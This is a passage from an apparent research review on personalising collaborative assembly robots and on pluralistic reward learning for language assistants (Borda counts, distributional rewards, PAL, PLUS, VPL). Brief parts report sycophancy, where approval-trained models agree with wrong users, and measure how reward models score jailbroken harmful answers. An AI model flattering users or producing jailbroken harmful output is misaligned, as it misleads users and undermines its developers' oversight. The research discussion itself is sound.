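| How the algorithm grouped people | Correct predictions | Out of 32 steps |
|---|---|---|
| By individual connections | 69.3% | 22.2 |
| By events | 79.6% | 25.5 |
| By events, then by order within each event | 82.0% | 26.2 |

Both improvements were statistically significant, but the second level adds less than one correct prediction per bookcase. The scores also overstate how well the robot predicts, because one that always predicted "bring nothing" would be right at least half the time if people fetch each part once. There are only 17 parts, and the first connection uses two of them, so at most 16 of the 32 steps need a delivery. More importantly, the researchers did not test a single model fitted to everyone. The results therefore show that events are a better basis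 for grouping than individual connections, but not how much a robot gains from using groups at all.

An online game tested whether the predictions save time. Of 80 people who started, 52 completed every round and the survey, and they took 17% less time with help than without it. This comparison also can't show the value of personalisation, because the alternative was no help, and the game was simple enough that players had only one high-level preference. COVID-19 restrictions prevented a full study with a real robot arm, so the researchers ran a demonstration with two people, whom they had told to build in different ways. An experimenter entered each of their actions by hand.

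### From a short task to a long one

Records of earlier workers are no help with a product that nobody has built yet. In *Towards Transferring Human Preferences from Canonical to Actual Assembly Tasks*, Nemlekar, Guan and colleagues (2021) instead had each person demonstrate a six-step task that took about four minutes. They used that demonstration to predict how the same person would build a model airplane in 17 steps.

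The two tasks have different parts, so the reward has to use features that both share. Two features record whether a step uses the same part or the same tool as the previous one. The others concern when a person does the hard steps:

- get it over with = effort × (1 − share of the task completed)
- leave it for later = effort × share of the task completed

If someone rates a step's effort as 5, the step adds 0.5 to the "leave it for later" feature when 10% of the task is complete and 4.5 when 90% is. A person with a high weight on this feature will do the step near the end. Each feature has separate versions for physical and mental effort, for a total of six.

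With 19 graduate students, the weights from the short task predicted 86.6% of the steps in the long one. Choosing at random among the steps possible at each point gave 54.3%, but random weights on the same features gave 82.8%. Most of the accuracy comes from the features and the limits on the order, and knowing the individual's weights adds only about two thirds of a correct prediction over 17 steps. The benefit was larger at the start, where the robot predicted the first step correctly for 11 of the 19 students, compared with one in three for random weights.

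A robot arm fetched the parts in Nemlekar, Dhanaraj and colleagues' *Transfer Learning of Human Preferences for Proactive Robot Assistance in Assembly Tasks* (2023). The system starts with the weights from the short task and adjusts them whenever it predicts the wrong step. If a worker does a step much earlier or later than predicted, it asks whether something else matters to them, such as how much space a part takes up. Data from 18 graduate students show how much the short task and the adjustments contributed:

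| Starting weights | Adjusted during the job | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| From the short task | Yes | 81.8% |
| Random | Yes | 79.2% |
| From the short task | No | 76.9% |

The short task adds 2.6 percentage points, so watching the worker on the real job seems to matter at least as much. Asking about missing features can matter more. In a follow-up with 10 students, asking raised accuracy from 71% to 84%, although the researchers had created the gap by leaving out the feature for keeping the same part.

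The students spent about 5% less time waiting with the robot that predicted their steps than with one that moved only on request, and 14 of the 18 preferred the predictive robot. The total time was nearly the same, at 588 and 593 seconds. Nemlekar and colleagues attribute this to large variations in how long the students took over each step, as they were not skilled assembly workers.

### Different goals or different routes

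In the bookcase study and both airplane studies, the researchers asked people to plan for speed. Users A and B may therefore have shared a goal but had different opinions about how to reach it. *Improving through Interaction* (2026) makes this distinction for robots that help with physical tasks, where the final goal is often objective but people differ in how they pursue it.

Habit could also explain the groups. Someone might join the boards first just because an earlier piece of furniture required it. Participants built the bookcase only once, so nobody knows whether they would have used the same order again.

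Some students left physically hard steps until late to avoid getting tired early, and another apparently attached the propellers last so that they wouldn't break. These choices may show that they cared about more than speed, or they may still be plans for finishing quickly, since tiredness and repairs also slow the work. The drilling task comes closer to a real difference in goals, because people who make the robot wait for all three screws accept slower work. The researchers' expert called them the "safe" type, but that describes their sequences and doesn't establish why they chose them.

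The order of a worker's steps often isn't enough to identify what the worker values. In *Selecting Source Tasks for Transfer Learning of Human Preferences*, Nemlekar, Sivagnanadasan and colleagues (2024) point out that many different reward weights produce the same sequence. They therefore choose short tasks in which any weights that fit a person's demonstration are also likely to predict the right actions in the long task. That is enough for a robot that only fetches parts, but the weights it learns may misrepresent what the worker values. Grouping people by reward instead of by action order, which the section on serving thirty simulated users describes, has the same weakness if the rewards are inferred only from such sequences.

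The difference matters when conditions change. Suppose two workers both leave the heaviest part until last, one to avoid fatigue and the other because the part blocks access to the bolts. If the factory installs a lifting aid, only the first has a reason to change their order. A simpler test would be to show each worker a faster order and let them practise it. Anyone who cares only about speed should switch, so a worker who goes back to the slower order once both are equally familiar presumably wants something besides speed.

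Several newer systems avoid the question by responding to the job in progress. In *Hierarchical Intention Tracking with Switching Trees for Real-Time Adaptation* (2025), a person aligns four pairs of connectors in any order, and the robot tracks which pair they are working on and pushes the aligned pairs together. The robot in Shahid, Moroncelli and colleagues' *GEAR* (2025) uses the worker's gaze to decide which part to fetch. Thirty participants found this less physically demanding than using a touchscreen. *TanCRAFT* (2026) describes a system that intervenes only when someone is about to put a piece somewhere incompatible with the rest, so people can use any workable order. These methods suit workers who change their minds, but a robot that waits for a glance has less time to fetch a distant part than one that predicted the step a minute earlier.

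Other systems have to infer what the worker is building as well as the order of assembly. *Uncertainty-Resilient Active Intention Recognition for Robotic Assistants* (2025) describes a robot that helps to build insect hotels, which come in several types with some unique parts. If the worker picks up an unexpected part, the robot has to consider that they may be following a different order or building a different type of hotel.

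### When the worker's order conflicts with the employer's targets

None of the experiments had an employer with production targets. The closest thing to one was the instruction to work fast, and Nemlekar and colleagues acknowledge that their bookcase model leaves out how actions affect the team's performance. A reward learned from a worker's choices reflects the employer's interests only to the extent that the worker considered them.

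There is already some evidence that workers can want a robot that a manager with a speed target would remove. In *Exploring Human-Robot Collaboration*, Arreghini, Iani and colleagues (2026) had 18 people build a seven-layer tower of coloured blocks from memory, alone or with a mobile robot. Participants took longer with the robot's help, yet 67% preferred a robot that brought blocks and pointed out errors without being asked.

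The surface-refinishing study found the opposite conflict. The automatic robot reduced the standard deviation of completion times from 33 seconds to about 8, which Nikolaidis and colleagues consider valuable because it makes production easier to schedule. But some participants wanted to keep control of the robot, and those who were fast with voice commands tended to prefer them (a correlation of −0.58). Making production more predictable for the employer may therefore take away a way of working that the most capable workers like.

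A robot that fetches parts also affects who decides the order of assembly. If it brings the parts it predicts the worker will need next, the worker decides. But an employer could impose an order without giving any instructions by having the robot bring parts in that order, since the worker can't attach a shelf before it arrives.

If the concern is speed, the company could at least calculate how much the worker's preferred order reduces output. Suppose that order takes 9.5 minutes and the fastest takes 9. Over eight hours, the worker would assemble about 50 bookcases instead of 53. If the next station on the line can accept only 50 a day, the line loses no output. Otherwise, the employer and the workers have to decide whether three more bookcases justify overruling someone, which data on assembly sequences can't settle.

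Designers should exclude assembly orders that produce faulty joints, because the customer is entitled to a bookcase that doesn't collapse, whatever order the worker prefers. They should also exclude orders that are likely to injure the worker, even if the worker would choose them. Within those limits, the robot can follow the worker's order. This resembles the navigation policy in which users could adjust the priorities but not switch off collision avoidance.

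Choosing tasks for the robot involves both the employer's goals and the worker's. A researcher quoted in USC Viterbi's *Robots Predict Human Intention for Faster Builds* (2023) wants robots to take over "non-value-added or ergonomically challenging tasks". Fetching parts adds no value to the product, but the walk to the storage area may be a worker's only break from standing at a bench.

Students who build one airplane for $20 can't tell researchers much about this, because they have no quota and don't repeat the same movement for years. *Learning and planning for optimal synergistic human-robot coordination in manufacturing contexts* (2025) included some workers, but its 15 participants were aged 19 to 31 and many were students or researchers. Other research covers a wider range of workers, such as the studies on assembly workers with cognitive disabilities cited in *A Review of Personalisation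 in Human-Robot Collaboration and Future Perspectives* (2025).

Experienced workers may also behave differently because their employer owns the robot. To learn individual preferences, the robot has to record who did what and how long they took, and a manager could use the same records to find the slowest people. Workers who expect this have a reason to follow the official order whenever the robot is recording, so the robot would learn what they think is safe to show instead of how they prefer to work.

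## Language assistants: raters who judge by different criteria

Language assistants come with far more human preference data than any of the robots discussed so far. Developers need these data for RLHF, and they pay people to say what they prefer, whereas workers on an assembly line may hide how they like to work. A language model also writes two answers in seconds, and a rater needs only a screen to compare them. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) uses HelpSteer2, a public collection of 21,000 pairs of answers with an average of 3.5 human ratings per pair. The FAPL robot, by contrast, learned to pass pedestrians from 1,500 comparisons.

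However, most of these data contain little information about why raters disagree. One rater may prefer detail and another brevity, but the reward model receives only the two answers and the rater's choice. That rater's criterion is therefore a hidden context, like the owner's taste in the parking study.

### What a pooled reward measures

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what happens when developers fit one Bradley–Terry reward to such data. The reward ranks options by their Borda count, a score from voting theory:

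Borda count of A = share of people who prefer A to another option, averaged over all the other options

The theorem assumes unlimited answers, an equal chance of asking about every pair, and a reward that can take any value for each option. The proof starts from the condition used in the corridor example, that each option's predicted wins must equal its actual wins:

sum of σ(r(A) − r(X)) over all other options X = sum of the shares who prefer A to X

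We can add ½ to both sides, as if A had also been compared with itself. The left side becomes F(r(A)), where F(t) is the sum of σ(t − r(X)) over all options X, including A. F is the same for every option and always rises with t, so one option has a higher reward than another exactly when it has more wins.

In the corridor, the close pass won 60% of its comparisons, the medium pass 50% and the wide pass 40%. The pooled reward ranked them in that order, although the medium pass had by far the highest mean utility.

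Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that the Borda count is an average of percentiles. It replaces each person's utility for an option with the option's rank among all the alternatives for that person, so strong feelings count for little. In their example, a chatbot advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for poor students. The chatbot learns to leave it out, so the other students miss information they badly need because the majority found it a minor annoyance. Giving less weight to strong feelings can also be useful, since it limits the influence of a few people with extreme demands.

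The Borda count doesn't always follow the majority, because the result depends on which other answers people see. Suppose 60% of raters prefer a short answer to a detailed one. If these are the only two answers, the short one gets the higher reward. Then a third answer is added, a padded copy of the detailed one that everyone likes less than the original. The 60% now rank the answers short, detailed, padded, and the other 40% rank them detailed, padded, short. The detailed answer now gets the highest reward, although 60% of raters still prefer the short one.

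| Answer | Preferred to short | Preferred to detailed | Preferred to padded | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Detailed | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Padded | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The detailed answer now has the highest reward, even though no rater's preferences have changed and the short answer still beats each rival 60:40. For a real assistant, the rivals are whatever answers the developers' models happened to generate.

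Raters can also exploit this. If the 60% falsely claim to prefer the padded answer to the detailed one, the detailed answer falls to 40% and the short one wins. Voting theorists have long known that the Borda count gives people a reason to misreport their preferences, and Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that RLHF does too.

Pooling does no harm if the hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every option, independently for each. The pooled reward then ranks options by their mean utility, so many ordinary rating mistakes do little damage. In other cases, such as the corridor example, comparisons alone may not reveal that order.

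### A spread of utilities for each answer

Like the parking score for Astro, an ordinary reward may not distinguish an answer that everyone finds mediocre from one that divides people. Distributional preference learning, which Siththaranjan and colleagues propose as a remedy, gives each answer a range of utilities. In the mean-and-variance version, each answer has a mean μ and a standard deviation s, and

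P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²))

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. The categorical version instead assigns a probability to each of several fixed utility values, so it can give a divisive answer two separate peaks. In both versions the spread represents disagreement, so it need not shrink as more data arrive.

The researchers tested both on a collection of ratings published by Anthropic. For half of the comparisons, raters had chosen the more helpful and honest answer, and for the other half the less harmful one. Mixing the halves without labels turns the criterion into a hidden context. To measure its effect, the researchers calculated

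r² = variance of the means / (variance of the means + average variance within answers)

An r² of 1 would mean that the answers themselves account for all the variation in utility.

| Training data | r², mean-and-variance | r², categorical |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness only | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both, mixed | 0.53 | 0.41 |

Both versions detect the mixture, since r² is lowest in the last row. But a single value is hard to interpret on its own, because an r² of 0.53 comes from mixed data in one version and from a single criterion in the other. A developer would need a cleaner set of ratings for comparison, and may not have one if they don't know what the hidden context is.

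A wide spread can also be a sign of a jailbreak, a prompt designed to trick an assistant into giving a harmful answer. Such an answer does well on helpfulness but badly on harmlessness, so its spread should be wide. A cautious developer can rank answers by the 1st percentile of their utility, which in the mean-and-variance version is μ − 2.33s. If a harmful answer has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, it scores −1.33. A refusal with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2 scores 0.03, so it ranks higher despite its lower mean.

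| Reward model | Scores jailbroken answer above safe one | Agrees with raters on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, helpfulness data | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary, harmlessness data | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary, mixed data | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean-and-variance, ranked by mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean-and-variance, ranked by 1st percentile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical, ranked by mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
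| Categorical, ranked by 1st percentile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The benefit comes entirely from the caution, because both new models do worse than the ordinary one when answers are ranked by their mean scores. The caution also lowers accuracy on helpfulness by about two percentage points. The researchers scored existing pairs of answers and did not train an assistant on these rewards, so it is unknown how much safer such an assistant would be.

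This kind of caution also penalises answers that divide people without seriously harming anyone. Suppose information about the Pell Grant is worth −0.1 to 80% of students and +2 to the rest. The mean is 0.32 and the standard deviation 0.84, so the cautious score is about −1.6, although nobody loses more than 0.1. Because the normal distribution is symmetrical, a large benefit to a few people widens it in both directions, which wrongly implies that others may suffer a large loss. The categorical version could avoid this mistake.

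### What comparisons cannot reveal about the spread

Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, found a more basic problem with the mean-and-variance version, which is that comparisons alone cannot identify the means and standard deviations. Adding a constant to every mean leaves all the predicted choices unchanged, and so does multiplying every mean and standard deviation by the same positive number.

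A single shift or stretch of the whole scale wouldn't matter much, because it wouldn't change r² or the ranking by 1st percentile. But raters compare answers to the same prompt, so by the same formula each prompt could have its own shift and stretch. The data then can't show whether people disagree more about answers to one prompt than to another, which is what a developer looking for contentious topics wants to know. Any such difference would come from how the neural network generalises.

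The proposed remedy is to add anchor labels, two yes-or-no judgements of each answer on its own: whether it clears a low bar, and whether it clears a high one. If z₁ and z₂ are the values at which Φ equals the probabilities of clearing the two bars, then

s = (high bar − low bar) / (z₁ − z₂) and μ = low bar + s × z₁

We can put the bars at 0 and 1. If 84% of people say that an answer clears the low bar and 50% say that it clears the high one, z₁ is 1 and z₂ is 0, so the mean and the standard deviation are both 1. If 98% say that another answer clears the low bar and 50% say that it clears the high one, its mean is also 1, but its standard deviation is only about 0.5.

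When the researchers trained reward models on HelpSteer3, another collection of human ratings, the ordinary Bradley–Terry model scored 79.4% on a standard test called RewardBench. The mean-and-variance model scored 78.7% without anchors and between 79.9% and 83.8% with them, depending on the anchors' source. None of the anchors came from people. An existing reward model or a language model scored each answer, and the researchers set the bars at fixed points in the range of scores. The improvement may therefore come partly from copying a capable judge. A single score per answer also doesn't show how much people disagree about it. To learn that, developers would have to ask several people whether the same answer clears each bar.

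### Raters as mixtures of shared ideals

A developer can see from a spread that people disagree about an answer, but an assistant can't use it to determine which side its current user is on. If the data identify the annotators, a model can represent each rater separately. Learning a full reward function for every rater would require a lot of data per person, so in *PAL*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) let raters share most of the model.

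PAL assumes that each person has an ideal answer and prefers whatever comes closer to it. A neural network f turns answers into points in a space where distance represents how different they seem to people. The model also learns K prototypes, which are ideal points that everyone shares, and each person i is a blend of them:

ideal of person i = w₁ × prototype 1 + … + w_K × prototype K

P(i prefers A to B) = σ(squared distance from B to the ideal − squared distance from A to the ideal)

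The weights are never negative and add up to 1. Suppose only length matters, measured in hundreds of words, with one prototype at 1 and another at 5. Someone with weights of 0.75 and 0.25 has an ideal of 2, or 200 words. An answer of 150 words has a squared distance of 0.25 from that ideal and one of 400 words has 4, so this person picks the shorter answer with probability σ(3.75), or 98%. Someone with the weights reversed has an ideal of 400 words and would almost certainly pick the longer answer.

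A second version, PAL-B, lets the ideal depend on the prompt, so someone can want a short reply to a factual question and a long one to a request for advice. It replaces the distance with a measure of similarity:

reward for person i = f(answer) · [w₁ × g₁(prompt) + … + w_K × g_K(prompt)]

The functions g₁ to g_K take the place of the prototypes, and everyone shares them. For a newcomer, the model has to learn only the weights, which amount to a single number when there are two prototypes. The researchers prove, for a simplified linear version, that if enough other people have contributed, the number of answers needed from each person grows with the number of prototypes rather than with the much larger number of dimensions in f.

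PAL-B was tested on summaries of Reddit posts against DPO, a standard method that trains one language model for everyone, and P-DPO, a personalised variant of DPO. PAL-B received ten comparisons from each new user.

| Method | Correct for known users | Correct for new users |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, one model for all | 58.9% | 55.4% |
| P-DPO, one model per user | 91.0% | 55.3% |
| PAL-B, two prototypes | 92.8% | 91.6% |

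P-DPO treats all newcomers alike, so the last column mainly shows how much ten answers help. The labels in this version of the data were also assigned so that a majority of raters preferred longer summaries and a minority shorter ones, instead of following the raters' own criteria. This made the task unusually easy, because two prototypes and one visible feature, summary length, describe such a population perfectly.

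The evidence from real preferences was weaker. On Pick-a-Pic, a collection of people's choices between AI-generated images, PAL did slightly better than the best earlier reward model (70.5% against 68.0%). But a version of PAL with a single prototype also beat the earlier model, so the gain doesn't show that modelling different people helped. Chen and colleagues blame the way many such collections are made, with strict instructions about which criteria to apply, so that raters' answers reflect the instructions more than their own wishes. To test PAL on images with substantial disagreement, the researchers had to create the disagreement themselves by tinting pictures red or blue for two invented groups.

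PAL also can't represent anyone whose ideal falls outside the range of its prototypes. In the length example, no blend of the 100-word and 500-word prototypes gives an ideal of 800 words.

### Matching the votes without knowing who voted

PAL doesn't work without annotator identity. Halpern and colleagues instead gave up on describing individuals and looked for a small set of rewards that reproduces the votes. Each reward j has a weight α_j, and the weights add up to 1. The set's predicted vote is

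predicted share preferring A to B = sum of α_j over the rewards that score A above B

The set is pairwise calibrated if this matches the raters' real share on every pair. In practice, the researchers allow a small average squared error, ε. Two rewards are enough for the corridor. One has weight 0.6 and ranks the passes close, medium, wide. The other has weight 0.4 and ranks them in reverse.

Finding a perfectly calibrated set is computationally intractable in general, even for a single prompt, but a good approximation needs few rewards. Picking k people at random and weighting their rewards equally gives an expected squared error of at most 1/(4k) on any pair. However large the population, 25 people are enough to keep the expected squared error to 0.01, which is equivalent to being off by about 10 percentage points.

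The real algorithm has no access to anyone's full reward. It fits a first reward to the vote shares, fits the next to the remaining errors, adjusts the weights and repeats. Sets of two to four rewards matched the votes on new prompts better than any single reward that picks one winner per pair. This held on all four data sets tested, though the "raters" in the largest were themselves reward models. Single rewards of that kind are a fairly weak benchmark, because they always predict 100:0 and so have a squared error of at least 0.16 on a 60:40 question. An ordinary Bradley–Terry reward can also predict 60:40, but a policy trained to maximise it would still give everybody the same answer. With a calibrated set of rewards, developers can train one policy per reward and let users choose among them.

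Rewards can match the votes without resembling real people's preferences. In the corridor, five rewards with a weight of 0.2 each also produce a 60:40 split on every pair if they rank the passes ABC, ACB, BAC, BCA and CAB. Yet 40% of their weight favours the medium pass, which was nobody's favourite in the original population. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that pairwise data can't show who likes what best, and that finding out would require richer questions, such as the rankings in the banana study. A data set must also record how several raters split on each pair, but developers often keep only the majority verdict.

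### Describing each user in words

Ideal points and reward weights are lists of numbers that users can't easily check. Nam, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to summarize user information for personalized reinforcement learning from human feedback*, represent each user with a short text instead. Their system, PLUS, has a language model read a user's past conversations and write a summary z. A reward model then reads the summary along with each answer:

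P(user prefers A to B) = σ(r(A given z) − r(B given z))

The summariser is harder to train than the reward model because nobody has examples of ideal summaries. The researchers therefore use reinforcement learning, and the summariser's reward is the logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the user's actual choice. The reward is −0.11 if that probability is 0.9, and −0.69 if it is 0.5, which is no better than chance. The researchers alternate between training the two models, so the summariser learns to include whatever helps the reward model predict choices.

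In a simple test, half the simulated users liked to talk about cats and half about dogs. An untrained summariser wrote that one user preferred "short, factual information", which was irrelevant. After training, its summary identified the user's interest in cats.

The researchers compared PLUS with a pooled reward, with variational preference learning (an earlier method that infers a latent user variable, described in the next section), and with a reward model that takes the full past conversations as input. The first two columns below come from simulated users who judged answers by two or four possible criteria, such as helpfulness and honesty. The last column comes from PRISM, a collection of conversations that 1,500 people in 75 countries had with about 20 language models.

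| What the reward model knows about the user | Two criteria | Four criteria | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (pooled reward) | 58.1% | 53.5% | 59.8% |
| Latent user variable | 58.4% | 54.2% | 60.4% |
| Past conversations in full | 59.6% | 57.2% | 60.1% |
| PLUS summary | 69.4% | 62.1% | 62.9% |
| The true criteria | 69.1% | 70.6% | – |

With two criteria, the summaries were as useful as knowing which criterion each rater used. Training the summarizer was essential, because summaries by the much larger GPT-4o gave only 59.3%, even with a larger reward model.

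PRISM is much harder. Its participants chose their own topics within loose guidance, and some conversations were about values or controversial subjects. The researchers trained on data from 1,000 people who had completed all six of their conversations, and tested whether a user's earlier conversations predicted their choices in a new one. PLUS was about three percentage points more accurate than the pooled reward. All the personalised reward models predicted poorly for people outside the training data. Part of the difficulty may be that people's preferences change from topic to topic, while the test relies on them staying the same. Six conversations are also very little material for describing a person.

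Nam and colleagues nevertheless report that the summaries help with new users when given to a stronger model. GPT-4o wrote answers with and without summaries for 308 people left out of training. Another reward model, using what people had said in a survey about the qualities they value in an assistant, preferred the personalised answers 72% of the time. No participant read the new answers, so the result shows only that the summaries steer GPT-4o towards what people say they want, as the second model interprets it. This is weaker evidence than the users' own choices would be.

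The person a written summary describes can read and correct it, which is a practical advantage. The written rules that Shankar and colleagues produced for assistive robots have the same advantage. But a summary can expose private information more plainly than a list of numbers, and Nam and colleagues recommend removing sensitive details before training.

### Preferences that form during the conversation

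All these methods treat a choice as evidence of a preference that already existed. Ghafouri and colleagues argued that annotators often form preferences on the spot. If so, a more detailed model of the rater may only describe a first impression more precisely. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (Blair and colleagues, 2025) assumes that people form preferences while being asked about them. In its method, a language model guides the user through a dialogue in which they criticise examples of a machine's behaviour and work out what they think. A second language model, the "verbal" reward model, then uses the dialogue to score new behaviour on that person's behalf.

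In studies with 30 people, these reward models predicted participants' judgements better than verbal reward models without the reflection. This may be because the dialogue helped people express what mattered to them, or because it gave them a view that they then applied consistently. If the preference forms during the conversation, the questions can shape it, and starting with questions about safety may make users more cautious than starting with questions about speed. Researchers could test this by giving similar people differently worded dialogues and questioning them again some weeks later.

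### Preferences that an assistant should not reproduce

Some disagreement comes from mistakes or prejudice, and a method that represents every rater faithfully will represent those too. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should not aim to match human preferences. They would train assistants to be competent within fixed limits of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. Everything else, including language, manners and legitimate trade-offs between values, could vary between users.

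Their best evidence is sycophancy, the tendency of models trained for approval to agree with users who are wrong. They also cite surveys in which people in rich countries underestimate how many of the world's children are vaccinated. Suppose 40% of raters share this misconception and prefer an answer that repeats it. PAL could learn an ideal point for them, a calibrated set would give about 40% of its weight to rewards that favour the false answer, and PLUS could include the misconception in its summaries of these raters. None of these methods can detect the mistake, because the ratings contain no information about vaccination. Prejudice and corruption raise the same difficulty. Kazeev and Phan warn that an assistant adapted to local preferences would help to arrange bribes in places where bribery is an ordinary way to get things done.

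Pluralists can reply that pooling ratings doesn't protect against prejudice. If 60% of raters share a prejudice, a pooled reward will usually apply it to everyone, whereas separate rewards at least let developers see it. Pluralists also accept limits. In their roadmap, Sorensen and colleagues call for all the *reasonable* answers to a question. Kazeev and Phan concede that leading pluralist frameworks recognise the need for constraints, but complain that the field treats them as secondary.

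Halpern and colleagues suggest neutral answers or refusals for some highly contested questions. They also prove that developers can remove outliers, meaning rewards that disagree with the population far more often than the best possible reward does, while keeping the rest of the set roughly calibrated. But rarity is a poor guide to whether a view is wrong, so this filter could remove a harmless minority taste and keep a popular prejudice. It may also remove nothing where people disagree most. In one of the four data sets, the average majority was only 63%, so even a reward that always sides with the majority disagrees with a random rater 37% of the time. If an outlier had to disagree three times as often, it would have to disagree 111% of the time, which is impossible.

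The two sides therefore differ mainly over what the fixed limits should be and who sets them. Accuracy is the easiest limit to defend, because developers can check a claim about vaccination, for example, against records. Lawfulness is harder to defend, because some governments require assistants to endorse particular claims, and developers there can't satisfy both the law and the other limits. Kazeev and Phan also leave some important choices open, such as whether to judge educational advice by its effect on earnings, autonomy or civic cohesion.

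Developers could keep the limits outside the learned reward, as the designers of the navigation policy did with collisions, and use ratings only for what remains. To decide which disagreements to leave to ratings, they need to know why people chose as they did. If raters only pick between two answers, developers can't tell whether a rater rejected an answer as false, which someone can check, or as too long, which is a matter of taste.

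## Simulated robots: inferring a new user's goal from a few answers

The mixture model in the banana study can't identify which shelf a robot's current user wants. In several later methods, the robot asks a new user to compare some behaviours and infers their goal from the answers. Researchers have tested three of these methods on simulated robots with scripted users. Because the researchers know these users' goals exactly, they can check whether the robot did what the user wanted, as well as whether its reward model predicted the user's answers.

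### A few numbers that stand for a user

Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, proposed a method called VPL that trains two neural networks together:

1. An encoder receives several comparisons that one user has answered. It gives a mean and a standard deviation for each number in the latent user variable z, which has between 8 and 32 numbers in the robot experiments.
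2. The computer draws a z from this distribution.
3. A reward network receives z and a state of the robot, and gives that state a reward.
4. The Bradley–Terry formula then gives the probability of the user's choice: P(user prefers A to B) = σ(r(A, z) − r(B, z)).

Nobody tells the encoder what z should represent. Training adjusts both networks to raise this score:

score = log probability of the user's answers − λ × distance between the distribution of z and the prior

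The prior is the distribution z is assumed to follow before a user answers anything, such as a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. This penalty keeps all users' z values in the same region, so a new user's z is likely to fall where the reward network has already been trained.

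The right weight for the penalty is hard to find. Suppose z is a single number, half the users want the top shelf and the other half want the bottom one. The encoder could place the two groups at +1 and −1, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The distance from the prior is then

½ × (1² + 0.5² − 1 − ln 0.5²) = 0.82

Without z, the reward network can do no better than give every answer a 50% chance, which has a log probability of −0.69. Knowing the user's group perfectly would raise this to 0. If the score counts one answer at a time and λ is 1, separating the groups adds at most 0.69 to the score and subtracts 0.82, so the score is higher when the networks don't use z. If λ is 0.1, separating the groups subtracts only 0.08. Poddar and colleagues varied λ between 0 and 1 in the robot experiments and set it to 0 for some of their language experiments.

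To train the robot, they draw a random z from the prior for each recorded trajectory, use it to calculate the trajectory's rewards, and give it to the policy as an input. The policy thus learns what to do for the whole range of users. After a new user answers some questions, the encoder infers their z and the robot can act without further training. This policy is steerable like the one for navigation, except that users don't set the weights themselves.

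Comparisons don't determine the scale of rewards, and different values of z produced rewards on vastly different scales, which makes it hard to train one policy for all users. The researchers therefore replaced the reward for each state with the average probability that the user would prefer that state to each of 1,000 sampled others. This is in effect a Borda count for a single user. It always lies between 0 and 1, and because it is calculated separately for each user, the majority's preferences can't override anyone else's.

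### Mazes, boxes and bowls

Poddar and colleagues tested VPL on four simulated tasks:

- A point moves through a maze to one of two goals, or one of ten in a harder version.
- A robot arm places a box in one of two positions on a table.
- A mobile robot puts a bowl in one of five places in a home, such as the desk or the sofa.
- A robot tidies five kitchen objects, which some users sort by material and others by function.

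A pooled reward led the point in the maze to a wrong goal. In the box task, the methods that didn't identify the user chose a position at random. VPL had a higher success rate than the pooled reward on every task, and in the maze it did about as well as a robot with access to each user's true goal. The paper shows these success rates in bar charts without exact numbers.

VPL also did clearly better than the pooled reward when the researchers increased the number of users in the bowl task from 5 to 100. Each user had their own ranking of the five places, out of 120 possible. This is less demanding than it sounds, because the robot only needs to know the user's favourite place, and four error-free comparisons are always enough to find it.

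The robot can also choose its questions by information gain, as in the banana study. The researchers report in one passage that this halved the number of questions needed, and in another that about two chosen questions did as well as about eight random ones. The robot chooses the questions once, after training, so every new user gets the same short questionnaire. In the tidying task, longer questionnaires helped because some questions were about objects that everyone puts in the same place, so the answers didn't distinguish one user from another.

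These results show that a handful of answers can be enough to infer a new user's goal when users fall into clear types and follow their goals exactly. Training needed far more data, with 5,000 sets of answers for the maze and 10,000 for the box. In the bowl task, the robot also only had to choose a destination, while ready-made routines handled the movement.

### A latent variable that makes no difference

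Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that VPL can end up ignoring z, a failure called posterior collapse. The encoder gives every user almost the same distribution over z, and the reward network predicts answers without using z, so VPL again learns a pooled reward.

Kim and Kim tested language models on two or four types of simulated user, each with a different criterion. To detect collapse, they counted active units, the numbers in z whose mean varies noticeably between users. With four types of user, VPL had no active units at any setting, and its accuracy was 57.0%, compared with 57.1% for a pooled reward. The penalty is very unlikely to have been the main cause, because λ was never above 0.00003. Kim and Kim suggest that complicated, ambiguous text is hard for the encoder to compress into a few numbers,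 and that the reward network can fit many answers from the text alone.

Active units don't guarantee that z is useful either. With two types of user, 88% of the units were active at one setting, yet VPL was only 0.1 percentage points more accurate than the pooled reward. In the comparison with PLUS, which summarises users in words, a latent user variable also gave almost no benefit.

Poddar and colleagues had reported much better results for VPL on similar data, with 74.8% against 49.8% for a pooled reward. But they had removed every question on which the two types of user agreed. A pooled reward can't beat 50% on the remaining questions, because each prediction is right for one type and wrong for the other. The pooled reward scored 62% in Kim and Kim's test, which suggests that their data still contained questions on which the types agree, leaving fewer questions where z could help.

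To stop the encoder from giving everyone the same value, Kim and Kim invent an opposite for each user by reversing all of that user's answers. If the encoder places the real user at +1, training pushes it to place the opposite at −1. This method and two other changes to the networks raised accuracy to 61.6% with four types of user, but only to 63.3% with two. Kim and Kim did not test the method on robots.

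### Describing goals by directions

Kalra and colleagues developed a method for robots called P3L, which doesn't need an encoder for users. It first turns each trajectory into an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises it. A network learns about movement by filling in hidden parts of recorded trajectories, and a further training step then decides which trajectories should be close together:

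- Without annotator identity, two partly hidden versions of the same trajectory should be close, and a different trajectory should be farther away.
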